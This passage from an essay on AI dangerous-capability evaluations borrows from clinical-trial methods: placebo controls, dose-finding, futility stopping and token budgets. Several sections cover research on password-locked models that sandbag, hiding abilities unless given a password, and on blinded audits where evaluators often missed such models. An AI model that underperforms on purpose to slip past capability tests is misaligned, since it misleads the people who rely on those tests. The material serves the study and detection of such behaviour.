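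Trials of effective antidepressants, for example, often fail to find a difference between the drug and a placebo. If patients on a new antidepressant recover as often as those on an established one, both drugs may have worked, or neither may have. Investigators can find out by adding a placebo arm. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial could detect an effect. Without a placebo arm, investigators have to rely on past trials of the established drug and on evidence that they ran the current trial well.

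An evaluator who sees 299 failures likewise can't tell whether the model lacks the capability or her methods can't bring it out. She can check the tasks and tools by running a model that openly shows the capability. To check the elicitation, she needs a positive control, a model known to have the capability but trained not to show it.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built controls of this kind in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Because they knew the score with the password, they could measure how much of the hidden performance each elicitation method recovered without it.

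Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Poor demonstrations worked less well, even in large numbers. Models fine-tuned on a weaker model's answers outperformed that model but often remained far below their own performance with the password. Reinforcement learning with only right-or-wrong marks still recovered most of the hidden performance in programming. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model produced too few correct answers to reward. An evaluator whose model breaks into the practice network 1% of the time could have the same difficulty.

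*The Elicitation Game* (2025) made the controls harder to unlock by also altering the models' internal processing when the password was absent. On a programming task, only fine-tuning unlocked these models.

### A blinded test of the evaluators

In both experiments, the researchers knew which models had hidden capabilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless given a password, and a second team had to identify those two without knowing how any of the models had been trained.

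The second team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal signals. It classified one of the five models correctly. Its report recommended only Cedar as fit to deploy, but Cedar was one of the two models with hidden abilities. Prompting had raised Cedar's scores less than it raised those of some harmless models.

With another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune, the team trained Cedar on one correct demonstration per type of task. Cedar then scored higher than it did with the password, and the team correctly identified it as locked. The team ran out of time to train Oak, the other locked model, on the hacking tasks where it was underperforming. When the researchers did this after the game, one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

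The password had raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so the demonstration probably added to Oak's abilities as well as revealing existing ones. Fine-tuning also raised the scores of some harmless models. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and several became almost unbeatable at noughts and crosses because the opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves from the demonstration. The method was therefore better at removing underperformance than at identifying it. Removing it matters more for a claim of absence, which depends on how well the model can perform. But if a control's score rises because of new learning, evaluators may overestimate their ability to uncover existing capabilities.

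*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) later matched fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models by editing their internal activations, although *The Elicitation Game* had found that activation steering failed. Evaluators should therefore be cautious about dismissing a whole class of methods because one version failed. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) built a larger set of 48 controls from three base models, with four kinds of lock. A varied set is useful because evaluators won't know why a real model is underperforming.

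A fair test must also not use the password during elicitation. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that an evaluator who knew the password wouldn't need to elicit anything. In its method, researchers supply the beginning of the locked model's answer, which recovers part of the hidden ability, and compare the model's behaviour then with its normal behaviour.

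### What a positive control can't show

The 3/n rule also limits what evaluators can conclude from positive controls. If a team unlocks all ten of its password-locked models, it can be 95% sure only that it would miss fewer than about 26% of similar models. Real models may not be similar, and Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards by fine-tuning.

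Researchers disagree about whether any test can set an upper limit on capability. Che and colleagues, cited in *Reference-Grafting*, argue that editing a model's weights or activations gives a more conservative, upper-bound estimate of what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart deny that evaluations can establish upper bounds, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have fully elicited a capability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for tests based on behaviour alone. A model can behave exactly like one that lacks an ability, so a claim of absence must assume the model is cooperating. Fine-tuning that removes underperformance makes this assumption more plausible, but evaluators can't be sure it has worked on a model they haven't deliberately locked.

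Password-locked models also test only one way of missing a capability. Greenblatt and colleagues designed theirs to test whether a method can reveal abilities that the right prompt would bring out. A team could unlock all of these models and still fail to think of the scaffold that succeeds 15% of the time on the practice network. To test for this, organisers could give a team an older model and a weak scaffold, then see whether the team could match a much better result that someone else had already achieved. Project Naptime's result with GPT-4 Turbo would have been a good example before it was published, but organisers would now need a similar result that the team had never seen.

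### Choosing a margin without a placebo

Evaluators could set the margin for a capability by working backwards from the harm they are willing to accept, since they have no earlier placebo-controlled trials from which to derive it. Suppose the developer's advisers expect criminals to make 100 attempts a year on networks like the practice one and would tolerate one break-in. The highest acceptable success rate is then 1%, and ruling it out takes 299 attempts with no successes. If they expect 1,000 attempts a year, the highest acceptable rate is 0.1%, and ruling it out takes almost 3,000 attempts with no successes.

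The number of criminal attempts is a guess, and the amount of tolerable harm is a judgement that developers rarely make explicit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve developers on how well they defined the risk they would accept, and all scored below 25%. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe", with no stated way to measure severity. When the concern is how much a model helps people, evaluators could compare them with a control group working without it. The control group is the nearest equivalent to a placebo group, but the comparison doesn't show how much extra success is tolerable.

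The margin may also need to allow for better elicitation methods. According to *Frontier Lag*, METR has shown that elicitation matters much more than the model version for some agentic tasks. Project Naptime's improvement was roughly fourteenfold. To allow for another gain of that size on the practice network, evaluators would have to rule out a success rate of 0.7% with their current method, rather than 10%. That would take about 425 clean failures instead of 29.

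It wouldn't be right to treat fourteenfold as a constant, of course, since it comes from one model and one set of tasks.

 The multiplication also fails when the current method has no chance of success, for example because the token budget is too small.

### Alert thresholds and safety buffers

Developers usually handle this uncertainty by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level. They test for precursor capabilities, easier abilities that they expect to appear first. The gap between a precursor and the dangerous capability is the safety buffer. Barnett and Thiergart found that Anthropic and Google DeepMind explicitly discussed such a buffer in their first frameworks, while OpenAI's framework and a later version of Anthropic's relied on one implicitly.

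A buffer has to last until the next test. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for better algorithms. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed to test after every sixfold increase. The 2025 version set an "alert threshold" for its early-warning tests, meant to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next round of testing.

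An alert threshold and a non-inferiority margin both leave room for error, but investigators can base M1, the assumed effect of the active control, on measured effects. Barnett and Thiergart know of no method for predicting how large the gap between a precursor and a dangerous capability will be, or whether there will be one. The two may appear together if the same improvement in training produces both. A new scaffold could also raise both at once with no further training. A testing schedule based on compute would not trigger another test in that case.

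### When OpenAI could not rule out a capability

In August 2026 OpenAI had to decide what to do about a dangerous capability before it had finished testing for it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra, later GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. To show that Astra was below the level, OpenAI would have had to rule out both.

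Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI still paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, monitored all agentic uses of the model for risky actions, and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the preliminary evidence as one reason for strengthening safeguards throughout training.

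In effect, OpenAI used the reversed null hypothesis, treating the capability as possibly present until it had evidence of absence. Anthropic had made a similar decision in May 2025, when it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them.

Later evidence supported OpenAI's caution. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra also took control of a computer through a well-protected browser and gained full administrator rights on a well-protected operating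 system.

Astra was a fairly easy case because OpenAI was responding to strong results rather than interpreting failures. OpenAI's August statement gave no success rate or other result that would have been low enough to rule out the Critical level. A developer that followed the same principle with a weaker model would need such a standard. Without one, it could never rule out the capability, however many attempts failed, and would have to keep the strictest controls on every model it built.

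## Ending repeated runs of one fixed method

A standard for ruling out a capability is easiest to set when evaluators have settled on one configuration and only need to decide how many attempts to make. Many evaluators choose that number in advance and repeat every task equally often, which can waste a lot of compute. A suite of 200 benchmarks with 1,000 questions each takes a million model calls to run five times, and many of those calls go to questions on which the model's performance is already clear.

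AISI has released optstop, a free software package that ends repeated runs of one fixed method early. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) explains how the package works and tests it.

### How optstop decides

Evaluators divide their attempts into groups, each usually covering one model on one benchmark. The package tracks the success rate on each task and the average across the group, and it can stop sampling for a single task or for the entire group.

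For a single task, optstop combines the results so far with a weak prior to calculate a credible interval, a range that contains the success rate with a stated probability (97% by default). Under the precision rule, optstop stops repeating the task once this interval is narrower than a width chosen by the evaluator.

Suppose the target is an interval 5 percentage points wide. After ten straight failures, the interval still runs from zero to about 25%, and mixed results would make it wider. Reaching the target takes about 58 straight failures. An evaluation with ten repetitions per task can't reach it on any single task, so any reduction in runs has to come from the group level.

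There, optstop uses a hierarchical model, which gives each task its own success rate but assumes that the rates in a group are related. For task i, with success rate θᵢ and sᵢ successes in nᵢ attempts, the model is:

- ln(θᵢ/(1 − θᵢ)) = μ + σzᵢ
- sᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, θᵢ)

Here μ is the group's centre, σ is how much its tasks differ, and zᵢ is a standard normal variable for each task. The package estimates all of these from the data. The model moves the estimated rate for a task with only two attempts towards the group's centre, while the estimate for a task with many attempts stays close to its observed rate. The group's score is the average of the θᵢ. When the interval for that average is narrower than the target, optstop skips all the group's remaining attempts.

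A stabilisation rule covers groups whose intervals narrow very slowly. The package fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths and stops if the line is almost flat, provided the decline isn't speeding up. Meeting this rule shows only that each extra attempt is narrowing the interval very little. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a blog post introducing the package, says there is nothing more to learn from the data at this point, which is a little too strong because more attempts would eventually narrow the interval further.

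Both rules assume that the observations in a group are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of the same results is equally likely. Evaluators have to run the tasks in random order, or optstop may end the run before the model reaches the hard ones. Inspect, the AISI evaluation software that optstop works with, can shuffle tasks but doesn't do so by default. If tasks differ a lot in difficulty, evaluators can split them into smaller groups, but each group then needs enough attempts of its own.

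### How much it saved

Pilditch tested the package in nine settings, combining three kinds of scoring (pass or fail, a 0–10 rubric, and a continuous score) with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 tasks, each attempted ten times. The package ran in "shadow mode", in which it records when it would have stopped but lets the run finish. Pilditch could then compare the shortened run with the full one on the same data.

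The package would have cut the number of planned attempts by 57% to 97%. Results from the shortened runs differed from those of the full runs by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1. Continuous scores allowed the largest cuts because each one carries more information than a pass or a fail. The cuts in the pass-or-fail settings were 59% to 84%.

Scores near 0% or 100% also took fewer attempts to estimate than scores near 50%. If attempts at a single task are independent, a 97% interval 5 points wide requires about 1,900 attempts at a success rate of 50% but about 360 at 5%. In the lowest-scoring pass-or-fail setting, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered hard mathematics questions correctly about 5% of the time, and testing would have stopped after 318 attempts.

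An average difference of 0.006 is negligible for most benchmarks, but on those mathematics questions a difference of about that size was more than a tenth of the model's score. If a developer's threshold were 1%, an error of 0.6 percentage points could easily change the conclusion.

A narrow interval can also miss the true value. In a separate simulation, 94% intervals from the hierarchical model contained the true average only about 80% of the time. This is probably because the interval describes the tasks the AI attempted, while the simulation compared it with the average of the larger population they came from. Pilditch states that optstop guarantees the interval's width, not how often it contains the true value. But an evaluator who reports that a capability is absent relies on the upper end of the interval being right.

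### Extra caution when successes are rare

A model that almost always fails produces a narrow interval quickly, before a rare success has had much chance to appear. As a safeguard, when the estimated success rate falls below 1%, the package multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so a 5-point target effectively becomes a 1-point target. For a single task, the number of consecutive failures required rises from about 58 to about 295. The safeguard also makes the stabilisation rule five times as strict.

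The main experiment never triggered the safeguard, because even its lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on artificial data with 200 tasks and ten repetitions each. In the hardest case the intended success rate was 1%, and the rate in the generated data was 0.65%:

| Multiplier | Attempts before stopping | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no safeguard) | 120 | 2.7% |
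| 5 (the default) | 910 | 0.8% |

Multipliers of 10 and 50 used 1,590 to 1,920 of the 2,000 attempts and improved the estimate only slightly.

The default multiplier did well here, but Pilditch had set the safeguard to start when the estimate fell below 10%, rather than the default 1%. The run without a safeguard stopped at an estimate of 2.7%, so a safeguard with the default trigger might not have started before the run ended. Evaluators who expect very low success rates should probably raise the trigger. They can also change the group-level prior, which is centred on 50% and puts most of its weight on rates between 5% and 95%.

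### A precise estimate or an improbable success

Pilditch distinguishes precision-based stopping from inference-based stopping, in which evaluators stop when they have enough evidence to decide between hypotheses. Wald's test is inference-based, and a futility rule also depends on a definition of success. The precision rule doesn't use a capability threshold.

On the practice network, where a 10% success rate is dangerous, this can make optstop stop too early or too late. Suppose the model succeeds in 50 of 590 attempts. The 97% interval runs from about 6% to 11%, which is narrow enough for a 5-point target, so optstop stops even though the evaluator still doesn't know whether the rate is above 10%. If instead the first 31 attempts all fail, Wald's test ends with a finding that the capability is absent, while optstop continues.

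Inspect's documentation, AISI's *Early Stopping*, suggests another use of early stopping, closer to a futility rule, in which evaluators skip a task's remaining repetitions after the model has failed it several times in a row. This is sensible for an ordinary benchmark but risky for a hazard task. If evaluators stop when the first five attempts fail, they will stop early on about 59% of the tasks on which the model has a 10% chance of success per attempt.

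Evaluators can't use any of these rules to decide whether to look for a better method, because a precise estimate of the simple prompt's performance doesn't show how well a scaffold would do. But they could use optstop to compare methods with fewer attempts during development, and use the attempts they save to try more methods. For the final test against a threshold, a rule designed for that decision is safer.

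### One success in many attempts

Even a correct success rate per attempt can make a model look safer than it is, because an attacker can try more than once. The scaffold's 15% rate gives an attacker about an 80% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If p is the success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which evaluators call pass@k.

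| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of breaking in at least once in a hundred attempts. For any small success rate p, the chance of at least one success in 1/p attempts is also about 63%, because the chance that they all fail, (1 − p)^(1/p), is close to 1/e, or 37%.

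This also changes what counts as a precise estimate. An interval from 0.3% to 5% is narrow enough for a 5-point target, but over a hundred attempts it corresponds to a chance of at least one success anywhere from 26% to 99%. If attackers can retry easily, evaluators should set their target for the chance of at least one success over the expected number of attempts, rather than for the rate per attempt.

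The formula can be badly wrong if attempts are not independent. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of attempts across a large set of networks. It might have a 1% chance on every network, in which case a hundred attempts at any one of them would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Or it might always break into one network in a hundred and never into the others. A hundred attempts at a randomly chosen network would then have only a 1% chance, because retrying would never change the result. An attacker who doesn't care which network he breaks into could try a hundred different ones and would again have a 63% chance.

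When success rates differ between tasks, applying the formula to the average rate always overstates the average chance of success from repeated attempts at the same task. Evaluators can avoid this by calculating the chance for each task first and then averaging. The hierarchical model provides the task-level rates, but with a minimum of about 0.25% to keep the calculation stable. Over 1,000 attempts, that minimum implies a 92% chance of success even on a task the AI can't do.

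Attempts at the same task can also depend on one another. If the evaluators' settings make the model produce nearly the same output every time, they may learn little more from a hundred attempts than from one. A server fault could make a whole batch fail. Pilditch acknowledges that treating related repetitions as exchangeable overstates how much information the data contain. In real attacks, earlier failures could raise or lower the chance that later attempts succeed, since an attacker may learn from each failure and a defender may fix the weakness the attacker was trying to exploit.

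### A stronger guarantee from CELEUS

Some methods do guarantee how often the interval contains the true value. *CELEUS* (2026) presents one for estimating a model's average score on a large, fixed set of questions. Its 95% intervals are anytime-valid, meaning the chance that any of them misses the true average is at most 5%, however often evaluators check the results and whenever they stop.

CELEUS reduces the number of answers evaluators have to grade. A smaller model helps predict the score on each question. The method then chooses questions whose predictions seem most uncertain, grades those answers, and uses the errors to correct the predicted average. It gives more weight to questions it was unlikely to choose, so that selective sampling doesn't bias the result.

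In a simulated test that allowed a 5% error rate, the earlier method Cer-Eval missed the true average 16% of the time, while CELEUS missed it 2% of the time. On three real benchmarks, CELEUS needed 54% to 62% fewer graded answers than a simpler anytime-valid method to reach a 5-point interval. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, it needed 3,242 graded answers instead of 8,144.

These savings aren't comparable with optstop's, because Pilditch measured savings against a fixed number of planned attempts, while *CELEUS* counts graded answers. Evaluators must first run the model on the full set of questions, because CELEUS's sampling rules use those outputs. This is useful when people do the grading, but it saves little on a hacking test, where the attempts themselves are expensive and a program can check the result. CELEUS also gives each question a single fixed score, so it can't estimate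 the chance of success over repeated attempts.

CELEUS's guarantee also requires wide intervals when the set of tasks is small. To support a claim about the wider population the tasks came from, CELEUS widens the interval by an amount that depends on the size of the full set. With 200 tasks, as in the optstop experiment, this adjustment alone makes the interval about 21 points wide, unless the interval is cut off at 0% or 100%. Reducing that width to 5 points would take about 3,500 tasks. Evaluators who only want the average on their own 200 tasks don't need the adjustment.

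Requiring a separate guarantee for each group of tasks can also make the overall result less precise. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) considers an idealised case in which evaluators keep an anytime-valid interval for every group and combine them into an overall interval. With nine equally important groups, the combined interval is at least three times as wide as one calculated from the pooled data. Evaluators who only need the overall result can pool the attempts, but they need the separate intervals to report each group or change the groups' weights later.

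## Weak doses and weak elicitation

Evaluators can estimate a success rate very precisely and still learn little about what a model can do if the token budget is too small for the task. Drug developers make a similar mistake when they test the wrong dose in a late-stage trial. A good drug can look useless if the dose is too weak, or so strong that many patients stop taking it.

### How developers choose a dose

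In a typical phase I trial, investigators give a low dose to a few people, then give higher doses to new groups until the side effects become too severe. The highest dose that patients can reasonably bear is the maximum tolerated dose. In phase II, investigators can randomly assign patients to several doses within this limit and compare the results. A large phase III trial then tests the best one or two doses.

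The benefit of many drugs rises quickly with the dose at first and then levels off. A common model is

E(d) = Emax × d/(d + D)

where d is the dose, Emax is the largest benefit the drug can give, and D is the dose that gives half of it. If D is 100 mg, a dose of 25 mg gives 20% of the largest benefit, 400 mg gives 80% and 900 mg gives 90%. Suppose investigators plan a trial with 90% power to detect the benefit of 400 mg but, for fear of side effects, test 25 mg. The benefit is a quarter as large, so the trial has only about a one in eight chance of success. They would need sixteen times as many patients to restore the power.

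*Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) examined 302 new drugs that companies first submitted to the FDA between 2000 and 2012. The FDA turned down 151 of them at first. Uncertainty about the dose was one of the problems in 24 of those cases (16%), usually because the company had not explored enough doses. Some applications had too little evidence that the proposed dose worked, while in others a lower dose might have worked with fewer side effects. The figure leaves out drugs that companies abandoned after a failed trial, so it doesn't show how often a weak dose hides a useful drug.

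In cancer treatment, the dose has more often been too high than too low. Chemotherapy developers usually aimed for the maximum tolerated dose, and many did the same with newer drugs that target particular molecules, although these may reach their full effect at a lower dose. Of 42 new cancer drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2015, 14 came with a requirement or commitment to study the dose further, according to *US FDA's Dose Optimization Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments of Oncology Approvals*. Companies had proposed the maximum tolerated dose for ten of the 14.

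The FDA set up *Project Optimus* to change this practice. The agency reasons that patients may take the newer drugs for a long time, and that too high a dose can make them stop a treatment that would have helped. It wants companies to randomise patients among several doses as early as possible, before the trials meant to support approval. In The ASCO Post's *How to Get the Dose Right*, FDA staff suggest that poor dose selection may also be one reason some targeted drugs are never approved.

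### Aducanumab

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. It can also cause swelling or small bleeds in the brain, particularly in carriers of the ApoE4 gene variant. In 2015, its developer, Biogen, began two almost identical phase III trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, which enrolled 3,285 patients in total. Each compared a low dose and a high dose with a placebo over 18 months.

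As *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* describes, carriers in the high-dose arms at first received 6 mg per kilogram of body weight, while other patients received 10. In March 2017 Biogen raised the carriers' dose to 10. Another amendment allowed patients who had paused treatment because of brain swelling or bleeding to build back up to their target dose.

Biogen planned a futility analysis for when about half the patients had reached the end of treatment. The company could declare a trial futile if that trial's conditional power was below 20%. The calculation assumed that the drug's effect in the rest of each trial would equal the pooled estimate from both trials so far. This assumption made sense only if the drug worked about equally well in both trials and its effect stayed the same over time.

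Neither assumption held. In data up to December 2018, high-dose patients in EMERGE had declined 18% less than patients on placebo, while those in ENGAGE had declined 15% more. These results almost cancel out, so the calculation projected very little benefit in EMERGE's remaining data. Suppose two trials are each half finished, with z-scores of 1.6 and −1.4. The first has a 67% chance of success if its own trend continues, but a 14% chance if its remaining patients show the average effect of the two trials, which is low enough to stop it under a 20% cut-off.

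Biogen announced on 21 March 2019 that it was ending both trials. It then analysed a larger data set that included results received after the futility cut-off. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on placebo, a statistically significant difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose had declined 2% more than those on placebo. NeurologyLive's *Aducanumab Heads to the FDA After Biogen Analysis Proves Positive* quotes the company's conclusion that "the result of the futility analysis was incorrect".

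The change of dose might explain why the trials disagreed. ENGAGE started a month earlier than EMERGE, and *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer’s disease* reports that 22% of ENGAGE patients reached full dosing, compared with 29% in EMERGE. An exploratory analysis also found that ENGAGE patients who received the high dose declined about as slowly as those in EMERGE, but it may be biased because it selected patients who tolerated the drug. Biogen also proposed the dose explanation after seeing the results, and a seven-point gap seems small for such different outcomes.

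*Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer’s disease space* recounts that the FDA's clinical review called the effect in EMERGE robust, while its statistical review questioned the trial's design and data. The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021, relying on evidence that it removed amyloid. The futility analysis had wrongly predicted that EMERGE would fail, but that error doesn't settle whether the drug helps patients.

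An evaluator who raises the token budget halfway through a test has a similar forecasting problem. They need either separate data for the new budget or a model of how success changes with budget.

### Gantenerumab

Investigators had better reason to suspect that the dose of gantenerumab, another antibody against amyloid, was too weak. *A phase III randomized trial of gantenerumab in prodromal Alzheimer's disease* (Ostrowitzki, Lasser and colleagues, 2017) describes SCarlet RoAD, which gave 797 patients with early Alzheimer's disease 105 mg, 225 mg or a placebo every four weeks. The developer, Roche, had based these doses partly on a 16-patient trial in which a dose equivalent to about 330 mg removed amyloid but also caused brain swelling and small bleeds.

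The monitoring committee checked for futility once half the patients had completed two years. It would recommend stopping if the trial had less than a 15% chance of reaching an effect size of 0.2, which was lower than the 0.35 in the original plan. The estimated chance was 6%, and Roche stopped the trial. On the main measure, patients had declined by 1.60 points on placebo, 1.69 on the lower dose and 1.73 on the higher, so neither dose showed any sign of slowing the disease.

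Some results suggested that the drug was having an effect. Brain scans showed 4.8% less amyloid after two years on 225 mg and no reduction on 105 mg. Levels of a protein linked to nerve damage also fell, and fell further on the higher dose. In patients whose disease was likely to progress quickly, some cognitive tests hinted at a benefit, though the main measure did not. Ostrowitzki and colleagues, several of whom worked for Roche or its subsidiary Genentech, concluded that the dose might have been too low. They described these analyses as exploratory and considered other explanations, including that the drug was inactive.

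In extensions of SCarlet RoAD and a sister trial, Roche then raised the dose to 1,200 mg every four weeks, more than five times the higher original dose. *Amyloid-Related Imaging Abnormalities With Anti-amyloid Antibodies for the Treatment of Dementia* reports that this removed a significant amount of amyloid over two years. But the extensions had no placebo group, so in 2018 Roche began two new randomised trials, GRADUATE 1 and 2, at higher doses than in the original trials. Neither showed a significant slowing of decline.

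Ostrowitzki and colleagues had good reason to want another trial. The response to dose and the effect on amyloid made it plausible that the dose had been too low, and only another trial could test that. But removing amyloid didn't guarantee that patients would benefit, and the failure at 225 mg was not evidence that a higher dose would help them.

Evaluators may see similar signs when a model gets further into a task with more tokens but never finishes it. They should then test a larger token budget, which takes days or weeks rather than years. If the model still fails, its partial progress doesn't show that it could have finished with even more tokens.

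### What larger budgets revealed

The strongest recent evidence that evaluators have been underdosing models comes from AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI and Irregular, a security company, ran models on some of their private hacking tasks with far larger token budgets than usual. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and models solved about 8% of its tasks only with budgets above 10 million.

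Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model with a 5% success rate at two million tokens, which might reach 30% at 50 million. On the practice network, where a 10% success rate counts as dangerous, this model would look safe at two million tokens. If its success rate rose by the same amount with each doubling, it would pass 10% at about four million.

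*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) extended this work to other kinds of task. It compared up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, two of them from AISI's earlier cyber evaluations. When a transcript grew too long, the software replaced its older parts with a summary so that the model could continue. On the five new benchmarks, models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but a separate AI judge ended the attempt after three equivalent answers in a row. In half the attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right.

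The table compares the usual budget on those five benchmarks with the largest one in the study.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
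| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual token budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on those benchmarks between one and ten million tokens. On AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

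More budget doesn't help on every security task, either. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, rose with spending. But extra spending made no meaningful difference on BOTS v1, which tests defensive work, and the highest-scoring model there used fewer tokens than some other models.

Token budget also affects time horizons, which AISI estimated for hacking tasks at an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%. For the strongest models, the estimate rose from roughly two hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. If a developer had set its capability threshold at eight hours, these models would have exceeded it only with the larger budget.

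Newer models gained more from large budgets than older models did. Among models released over the previous year, the estimated horizon grew about 60% faster from one model to the next when AISI used 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. A budget that was adequate for last year's model may therefore be too small for its successor. The newest model in AISI's data dates from April 2026, so 50 million tokens may not be enough for models released since.

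### Reading a whole curve from one set of attempts

AISI recommends reporting capability as a curve over budget instead of a single score. Evaluators can draw this curve more easily than drug developers can. Developers need a separate group of patients for each dose, but an attempt with a 50-million-token limit also shows what would have happened at any lower limit. McFadyen and colleagues recorded the point at which each attempt first earned its best score. For pass-or-fail tasks, the curve is

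S(t) = (attempts that had succeeded by t tokens)/(all attempts)

The curve is only approximate at lower budgets, because a model that knows it has fewer tokens may work differently. It also can't go down, since a success counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in attempts without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, and most of all on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Counting the best answer makes more sense for a break-in, where an attacker can see that it worked, than for a weapon design that the attacker can't easily test.

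A flat curve may also mean that the models didn't use their full token budget. On HealthBench, almost every attempt ended because the model kept repeating its answer, and at most 0.5% reached the limit of ten million tokens. This is like a trial in which patients take only part of a high assigned dose. The flat curve is good evidence that the models could not produce new answers under this scaffold, but it doesn't show what ten million tokens of productive work would achieve. Evaluators should report both the number of tokens each attempt used and the number it was allowed.

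HealthBench scores did improve when models had several attempts. For this comparison, McFadyen and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it scored above the median of 0.38. Splitting the same total token budget among ten independent attempts, instead of using it all on one, raised the share with at least one success from 50% to 78%. On Humanity's Last Exam the share rose from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath it rose only from 63% to 65%, and some of the newest models did slightly worse. Evaluators therefore need to decide both how many tokens to allow and how to divide them among attempts, much as doctors choose both a dose and a schedule.

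### Where the comparison with dose fails

A token budget resembles a dose because budgets can be ordered from small to large. Most other parts of elicitation have no such order. For example, there is no clear way to rank a scaffold that takes notes against one that runs three copies of the model. McFadyen and colleagues used one fairly simple scaffold throughout and describe their results as a conservative lower bound, since a scaffold built for the task might do better at every budget. Even if larger budgets stop improving performance with one scaffold, [a new kind of method](#) might still improve it.

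Toxicity also sets a maximum drug dose, but a token budget has no equivalent limit. Extra tokens may stop helping, but they don't injure the model, and a richer attacker can always buy more. Evaluators therefore have to base the maximum on the estimand, by asking how much the people they are worried about could spend. AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average with a 50-million-token limit, and none cost as much as $60, so almost any criminal could afford them. As tokens get cheaper, the same criminal can afford a larger token budget.

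Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose attempts cost $1 each on a small budget and succeed 2% of the time, so a success costs $50. On a medium budget they cost $5 and succeed 20% of the time, or $25 per success. On a large budget they cost $20 and succeed 22% of the time, or about $91 per success. An attacker trying to save money would choose the medium budget. But this measure only identifies the cheapest way to succeed. A government attacking a single valuable target might gladly pay for the large budget to raise its chance of success from 20% to 22%.

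### The smallest informative budget

AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which would be found by raising the token budget until a model's reach stops growing. McFadyen and colleagues define reach as the share of tasks a model solves in at least two independent attempts, which excludes most lucky successes. As in dose finding, evaluators would explore a range first and then choose a budget for the main test. Below that budget, a failure may mean only that the model ran out of tokens.

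They would also need a rule for deciding when growth has stopped. McFadyen and colleagues use one for overall scores, based on the gain from the last doubling of the budget:

g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit)/log₁₀(2)

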